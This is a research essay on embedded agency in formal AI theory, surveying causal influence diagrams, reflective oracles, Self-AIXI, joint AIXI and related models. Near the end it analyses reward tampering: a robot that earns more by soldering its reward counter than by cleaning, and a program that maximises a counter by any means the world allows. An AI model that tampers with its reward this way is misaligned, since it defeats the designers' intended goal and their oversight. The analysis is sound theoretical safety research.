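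### What the experiments leave fixed

Which system counts as the agent depends on how long the experimenter waits for it to adapt. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an installed thermostat would behave as before, but its designers would have built a different one had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, reinforcement learning usually counts as an agent, but the finished policy does not. For a trained robot, the decision node represents the choices of a training process that may have ended before the robot entered the room.

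The analyst must still choose the variables. If the graph leaves out a utility, the procedure labels the variables that feed into it as utilities. If the graph leaves out a decision, the procedure labels the variables affected by it as decisions. Kenton and colleagues call the labels "frame-dependent". They also require a clear way to measure and set every variable and mechanism, so the experimenter must be able to act on the system from outside. Their proof that the procedure finds the right diagram also assumes that agents always choose optimally and can respond to every change the experimenter makes.

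A more serious restriction for an embedded agent is that mechanisms can affect ordinary variables and each other, but no ordinary variable can affect a mechanism. The procedure reports an error if it finds such an arrow. The mouse can change its decision rule between trials, but an anvil that falls during a trial cannot change the rule. The 2018 equation for the policy did allow this kind of effect, because the state was one of its inputs.

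The procedure also does not handle the agent with a readable reward function. Kenton and colleagues consider two agents, where the first agent's action affects only the second agent's utility and the second agent's action affects both utilities. The first agent's decision rule can still affect its own utility, because the second agent's rule may respond to it. The two-layer graph shows this path, but the assumptions of the proof exclude agents that use it. For such an agent, the procedure misclassifies the decision as a chance variable. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to benefit through their own decision rules.

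Later work has developed the second layer. In a graph with mechanisms, setting an action and setting the rule behind it are different interventions, so the graph can represent the prisoner's dilemma between copies as two actions with related rules. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses such graphs to distinguish the main decision theories, which disagree about how an agent's choice should affect its beliefs about the results. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses explicit "rationality relations" to describe how agents choose their decision rules, for example by picking the best response to everyone else's. The choice of rules, which *Agent Incentives* left to the analyst, becomes part of the model, though the analyst still supplies the relation.

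*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) replaces these relations with functions, which gives the mechanisms their own causal model, which may contain cycles. Each decision rule now has an explicit cause. But this model contains only mechanisms and is separate from the model of ordinary events, so a falling anvil still cannot affect the rule. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses plain diagrams to study how to get AI systems to reveal what they know, and it again obtains its probabilities from a diagram "along with the agent's policy".

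Researchers also disagree about whether there is an objective boundary to find. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, which includes choices about what lies inside the agent and which variables to use when deciding whether the system causes its own actions. On this view, drawing a decision node is no more artificial than singling out an agent in any other way, because every method requires the analyst to choose a boundary.

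*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It instead proposes three levels of information processing, of which only the highest allows genuine agency. But its account begins with a system that receives information from its environment through "some sensory mechanism", so anyone who applies it must already have decided where the environment ends and the system begins.

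## Whether the agent itself fits inside its world model

A designer who draws a causal influence diagram looks at the agent and its world from outside. An embedded agent cannot do this, because it is inside the world it has to predict, and the computer it uses to make predictions is only a small part of that world.

The reward-tampering models do not address this problem. A TI-considering agent predicts its later selves, but in the diagram its planning takes no time or memory, and the agent can be more powerful than the world it plans for. Researchers in universal AI have worked on the problem in a separate series of models descended from AIXI. Some of these models limit the agent to the computing power its world can supply, and others let the agent represent itself, but doing both is much harder.

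### An agent on the environment's tape

AIXI, run exactly as defined, would compute forever and never act. Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality* avoids this by defining the ideal agent as the best program that a given computer can run in the time available, but the computer is still outside the environment. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) moved the computer into the environment in two stages.

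In the first stage, the environment holds the agent's code and memory and can rewrite both. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment determines the actual one. The environment can read anything in the agent's memory, which removes the need for an action channel, and can write there, which removes the need for an observation channel. But an infinitely fast outside device still runs the code, as in their 2011 model.

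In the second stage, the environment runs the code too. The agent is now a string of bits on one of the environment's own tapes. Its value is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big],$$

where $\pi_t$ is what the agent's tape contains at time $t$, $\rho$ is an estimate of how the world behaves, $u$ is a utility function and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. The formula contains neither actions nor observations. The best agent is the initial string $\pi_1$, up to a certain length, that has the highest value.

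Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. The agent's calculations take time because the automaton has to carry them out. Suppose a glider will hit the heart after 30 steps. A program that needs 50 steps to calculate the perfect escape survives for only 30, so a crude program that dodges after 10 steps does better.

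The agent therefore cannot have more computing power than its world provides, and the world can damage or erase it. But the formula does not require the agent to model itself or anything else. The best program will deal with self-reference only as far as is useful. Someone outside the formula must search through all the initial strings. Orseau and Ring accept that only whoever writes the initial program, such as a programmer, makes a genuine choice, and add that programmers are also part of the environment.

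MIRI's *New paper* (2014) presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who considered Orseau and Ring's model a better fit for the real world than the usual framework. But they warned that an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment can put off an important task forever, because each version trusts a later one to do it. Wyeth and Hutter think the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Orseau and Ring themselves acknowledge how little anyone knows about $\rho$, which stands for the universe.

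### Reflective oracles

AIXI cannot be one of its own hypotheses because it is harder to compute than any of them. Adding more powerful programs to its mixture does not help by itself, because an agent that averages over more powerful programs usually becomes more powerful too. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) treats this as a fundamental flaw because the real world contains systems as powerful as the agent.

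The obstacle is a form of the liar paradox. If a predictor could calculate what every program will output, a program could use it to predict its own output and then do the opposite. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does machine $T$ output 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$?" $T$ may also consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$.

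A machine could query an oracle about whether the machine will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answered yes seven times in ten, the machine would output 1 three times in ten, so the oracle should always have answered no. But if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so it should have answered yes. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes and no with equal probability.

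Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that with such an oracle, the agent is no more powerful than its hypotheses. A Bayesian mixture of all machines that use the oracle is itself a machine of this kind. So is the best policy for that mixture. With two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

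$$\tfrac12\big(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.8 and $\beta$ 0.6, the probability is 0.6 and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which costs the agent nothing.

Reflective AIXI can therefore consider worlds that contain other agents like itself. Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their procedure guesses approximate answers to the first few questions, checks them by running the machines for a limited time, and backtracks if it cannot extend them consistently. In this respect, reflective AIXI is easier to approximate than the original. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that successive guesses can approach an agent nearly as good as AIXI, but not AIXI itself.

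An agent that can consider the right hypothesis may still act badly. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies, where the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads and loses two rounds in three. Neither changes its play if its prior makes it nearly certain that any deviation will lead to zero reward forever. Agents that explore enough learn to play nearly best responses to each other.

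The agent's own actions also remain outside its model of the environment. Leike and colleagues write that they are "only *contextual*, and not part of the environment distribution". MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* describes an environment that may contain *other* agents as a non-distinguished part. Reflective AIXI's environment may contain an exact copy of it, but it still treats its own next action as a free input. It also does not fit inside any physical world, because it assumes unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, but call this limitation serious.

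### An agent uncertain of its own policy

AIXI takes for granted that it will choose the best action in every later cycle. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* in 2023, predicts its later actions instead. Besides a mixture $\xi$ of environments it has a mixture $\zeta$ of policies, and each action it takes is evidence about which policy it is following. It chooses

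$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if, after history $h$, it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

Catt and colleagues wanted to explain why systems such as AlphaZero work well. These systems train a network to predict the moves a search finds, so they don't have to repeat the full search. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

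Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. One condition is that the class of policies the agent considers contains the agent's own policy. They did not construct an interesting class with this property, but Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor did, using reflective oracles, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

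Another condition, that the agent be "sensible off-policy", is harder to justify. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that it essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives an example in which the condition fails. An agent on an island would prefer to be on the next one. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps in because it assumes it will then act sensibly and swim. Self-AIXI stays on the island if it thinks it is less than 50% likely to swim once in the water, and because it stays, it never learns that it would have swum.

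*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repeats the criticism of the proof and suggests that Self-AIXI should occasionally act at random. For example, an agent that happened to jump into water could learn that it can swim. With this change, the agent provably becomes nearly optimal in the long run without the disputed assumptions, but learning through random actions is risky.

Catt and colleagues do not present Self-AIXI as an embedded agent. They say other work goes further by dropping the dualism of reinforcement learning. Wyeth agrees that Self-AIXI makes little sense as a theory of embedded agency, because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world.

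### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to remove that separation is to predict actions and percepts together. Critics had generally assumed that this would not work, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before Wyeth and Hutter did in 2025. Their *joint AIXI* uses Solomonoff's universal distribution for the whole history:

$$\xi_U(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t).$$

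Here $e_t$ is the percept in cycle $t$, which includes the reward. Each $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis that generates the actions as well as the percepts, and $w_i$ is its prior weight. AIXI's programs, by contrast, read the actions as input. To predict the next percept after history $h$ and action $a_t$, joint AIXI divides one joint probability by another:

$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}.$$

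An action is now evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable. Under the first, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9 and pressing earns a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses with probability 0.1 and pressing earns nothing. For joint AIXI, pressing raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, so pressing is worth 0.9. Given the same two reward rules, AIXI would value pressing at 0.5, because it does not treat its own choice as evidence about which rule is true. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action.

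Joint AIXI may be unable to learn. The usual guarantees for Solomonoff's method apply when one of the hypotheses generates the history, but here the agent generates half of the history, the actions, and is harder to compute than any hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

In their simple test environment, the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit back as its reward. AIXI learns this easily. If the program that copies the action is 20 bits long, it starts with a weight of about one in a million, and its predictions are always correct. The probability that AIXI's mixture gives to the series of percepts can never fall below that weight, so AIXI cannot keep assigning low probabilities to the percepts it receives.

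Joint AIXI has no such protection. Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, who constructed a sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, yet the probability that the universal distribution gives to the correct repeated bit keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. If the adversary uses the odd bits of this sequence as actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole series of percepts shrinks towards zero. If the shortfall is 0.1, for example, that probability drops below AIXI's one in a million after 132 steps with that shortfall.

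Therefore, joint AIXI's predictions do not *dominate* AIXI's, meaning there is no positive constant *c* for which joint AIXI's probability is always at least *c* times AIXI's. Proofs that AIXI learns depend on dominance, so they do not apply to joint AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's predictions do not dominate joint AIXI's either.

*Normalisation* repairs the failure in deterministic environments. It divides each of the universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol by their sum, which can be less than 1 because some hypotheses allow the history to end. If the distribution gives 0.6 to the correct bit, 0.001 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.399 to no further bit, normalisation raises the correct bit's probability to $0.6/0.601$, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after normalisation, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic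 environment that their hypotheses cover, whichever actions the adversary chooses, as long as the history continues forever. In the copying environment, then, joint AIXI continues to suspect that the history may stop, but it does not come to expect the wrong bit.

That suspicion is not obviously a mistake for an embedded agent, because a history that ends is a natural way to represent the agent's destruction, and normalisation rules out such histories. Wyeth and Hutter also think their positive result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, though they leave the question open.

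Wyeth and Hutter themselves acknowledge an important limit to the negative result. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, so it may never choose the ones that defeat it. The troublesome sequence cannot be computable, though joint AIXI might still produce it, since joint AIXI need not be computable either. But in the copying environment, an agent that learned to output 1 every time would produce an unbroken series of ones, which the universal distribution predicts easily. It remains unknown whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

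Wyeth and Hutter mention a variant that may avoid the problem. It still predicts using joint hypotheses about the whole history, but it weights each one only by how well it has predicted the percepts, so the agent's own actions no longer count as evidence for or against it. This variant does dominate AIXI's mixture.

### When the environment corrupts the agent's actions

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth combines the joint distribution with a reflective oracle. The agent's hypotheses can then include the process that generates the history, so the ordinary learning guarantees apply again. The resulting agent, *self-reflective AIXI*, plans only one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does, and predicts its later actions instead of assuming it will control them.

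This matters where the world can affect an agent other than through its percepts. In an example Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. If the robot's record shows the actions it actually took, AIXI has no reason to blame the room. It attributes each bad result to the bad action it took and intends to take a good one next time. So it keeps going back, much as the Q-learning agent kept drinking the whisky in Langlois and Everitt's gridworld.

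Suppose clearing the room properly is worth 4, a visit where the robot misbehaves is worth 0, and cleaning the corridor is worth 2. AIXI always values the room at 4. If self-reflective AIXI has learned that it misbehaves on three out of four visits, it values the room at 1 and cleans the corridor.

Wyeth and Hutter devised an alternative, *hardened AIXI*, which recalculates at every step which actions it must have chosen in the past. It can then attribute any difference between the chosen and actual actions to the environment. It can also handle a fault that always swaps two actions, by learning to select one when it prefers the other. Self-reflective AIXI selects the action it prefers, so the other one is carried out.

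Wyeth shows that, given a reflective oracle, it makes little difference whether an agent starts with one joint distribution over itself and the world or a separate distribution for each. Either approach gives the other's hypotheses at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives them. Self-AIXI can therefore come close to learning that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not.

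Self-trust remains a problem, however. An agent that assumes it will act well later will swim to the next island, but it will also walk back into the radioactive room. If it instead predicts its later actions, it avoids the room but may never leave the island. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing well. In an edit to the post, Wyeth reports that the proof is broken because the agent may undervalue actions it does not take. Wyeth also doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

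The model also helps a little with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that read its own source code could become very confident about its next action, but the universal distribution gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent can always calculate the value of taking the other bill. Wyeth leaves open whether that calculation gives sensible results when the probability is tiny.

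The agent is still too large to fit inside its world. Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computing power, because an agent with AIXI's resources has no use for a calculator or a notepad. Any agent in a world with limited computation must itself be limited, so Wyeth concedes that studying unlimited embedded agents risks producing a "theory of nothing". The defence is that some problems, such as radiation damage, have little to do with how much computation is available. Wyeth also thinks the critics are asking for a lot, since a complete theory of bounded embedded agents would amount to a design for superintelligence.

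### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., November 2025, with Hutter as a co-author) develops joint prediction on a much larger scale. Its agents form beliefs about *universes*, each of which describes how the agent and its surroundings develop together, including how the agent learns. The framework uses reflective oracles so that the agents' hypotheses include the universe they are in.

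Meulemans and colleagues are mainly interested in groups of agents. To predict another agent, an agent has to consider what the other expects of it, which leads to an endless regress if each agent leaves itself out of its world model. Agents that predict themselves as part of a universe can form consistent predictions of one another.

They also learn from their similarity to others. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, with the same payoffs as before, an agent may be unsure whether it faces a copy. If it assigns probability 0.9 to the other player making the same choice, its expected payoff is $0.9\times2=1.8$ from cooperating and $0.9\times1+0.1\times3=1.2$ from defecting, so it cooperates. It would do so whenever that probability was above 0.75. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other player's would defect.

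A preference for simple universes encourages this kind of reasoning. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior over universes always makes the agent's policy at least somewhat informative about its environment. Whether this is a strength depends on one's decision theory. Some philosophers reject evidential reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's.

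### Damage and reward in these models

A model can include the agent in the world without covering everything that can happen to it. The models differ considerably in how they treat damage to the agent, and less in how they treat its reward.

| Model | Damage to the agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Space-time embedded intelligence | The world can alter or erase the agent | A utility function outside the world scores the history |
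| Reflective AIXI | Hypotheses include damaged copies, but not a change in how the agent itself chooses | Part of the percept |
| Self-AIXI | The agent can learn that its behaviour changes after certain events | Part of the percept |
| Joint AIXI | Represented in its predictions, ignored in its plans | Part of the percept |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Treated explicitly, as corrupted actions | Part of the percept |
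| Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence | A universe can include it, but the main subject is other agents | The agent maximises reward, as AIXI does |

Joint AIXI's hypotheses generate actions, so one of them can describe a falling anvil after which the agent outputs only zeros. Yet when joint AIXI plans, it assumes, as AIXI does, that it will choose its later actions by maximising, so it expects to keep choosing good actions after the anvil has landed. Like the "ignorant" agents of the 2016 self-modification paper, it ignores changes to itself when planning, even though its hypotheses can represent them.

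None of these changes removes the incentive to tamper with reward. Over 100 cycles, the robot that can solder its reward counter at 1 earns 90 by doing so and 60 by cleaning. An agent that predicts its own actions might doubt that it will finish soldering. If failure means giving up after ten wasted cycles and going back to cleaning, it earns 54, so soldering is still the better plan when the chance of finishing is more than one in six. A more accurate self-model would only help a competent agent predict that it can finish.

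Orseau and Ring's model has no reward channel. Their utility function need not appear anywhere in the agent, so the world cannot rewrite it, but the agent can still exploit it. If the designer's utility function depends on a counter in the world, the best initial program is one that maximizes the counter by any means the world allows. The universal-AI models are more useful than the reward-tampering models for studying how the agent predicts itself, but much less useful for studying what it should want.

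### What Hutter's surveys leave out

Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 paper includes a short survey of embedded versions of AIXI. It covers reflective oracles, Self-AIXI and space-time embedded intelligence, and briefly mentions two more distant approaches from decision theory. It does not list any of the papers on reward tampering, although Hutter co-wrote several of them. The only work by Everitt that the paper cites is a 2015 paper on decision theory.

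The Self-AIXI paper, another of Hutter's, also leaves out work on reward tampering in its section on agents that model themselves. There, Catt and colleagues mention Orseau and Ring's work on self-modification and space-time embedding, and the 2016 paper on the grain of truth. This second omission strengthens the evidence that Hutter regards reward tampering as a different subject from embedding AIXI in its world.

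Wyeth and Hutter's survey and Catt and colleagues' classification are weak evidence about whether the reward-tampering models accept part of the embedded-agency critique. Wyeth and Hutter deliberately cover only the most direct modifications of AIXI, and the 2021 paper falls outside that scope because it uses Markov decision processes and does not modify AIXI. Their survey also omits Ring and Orseau's 2011 model, which has a strong claim to be about embeddedness because it puts the agent's code in the environment. Catt and colleagues are loose about which works they count as dropping dualism. They include the grain-of-truth paper, even though the agent's actions in it are still inputs from outside.

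Hutter's 2018 report with Everitt classified the work differently, introducing its policy node under the heading "Modeling Embedded Agents". The later surveys suggest that he now requires an embedded AIXI's hypotheses to include the process that generates its own actions. The reward-tampering diagrams were never meant to meet that standard, since they describe what an agent can affect and gain from but don't specify what kind of computation could contain such a description of itself.
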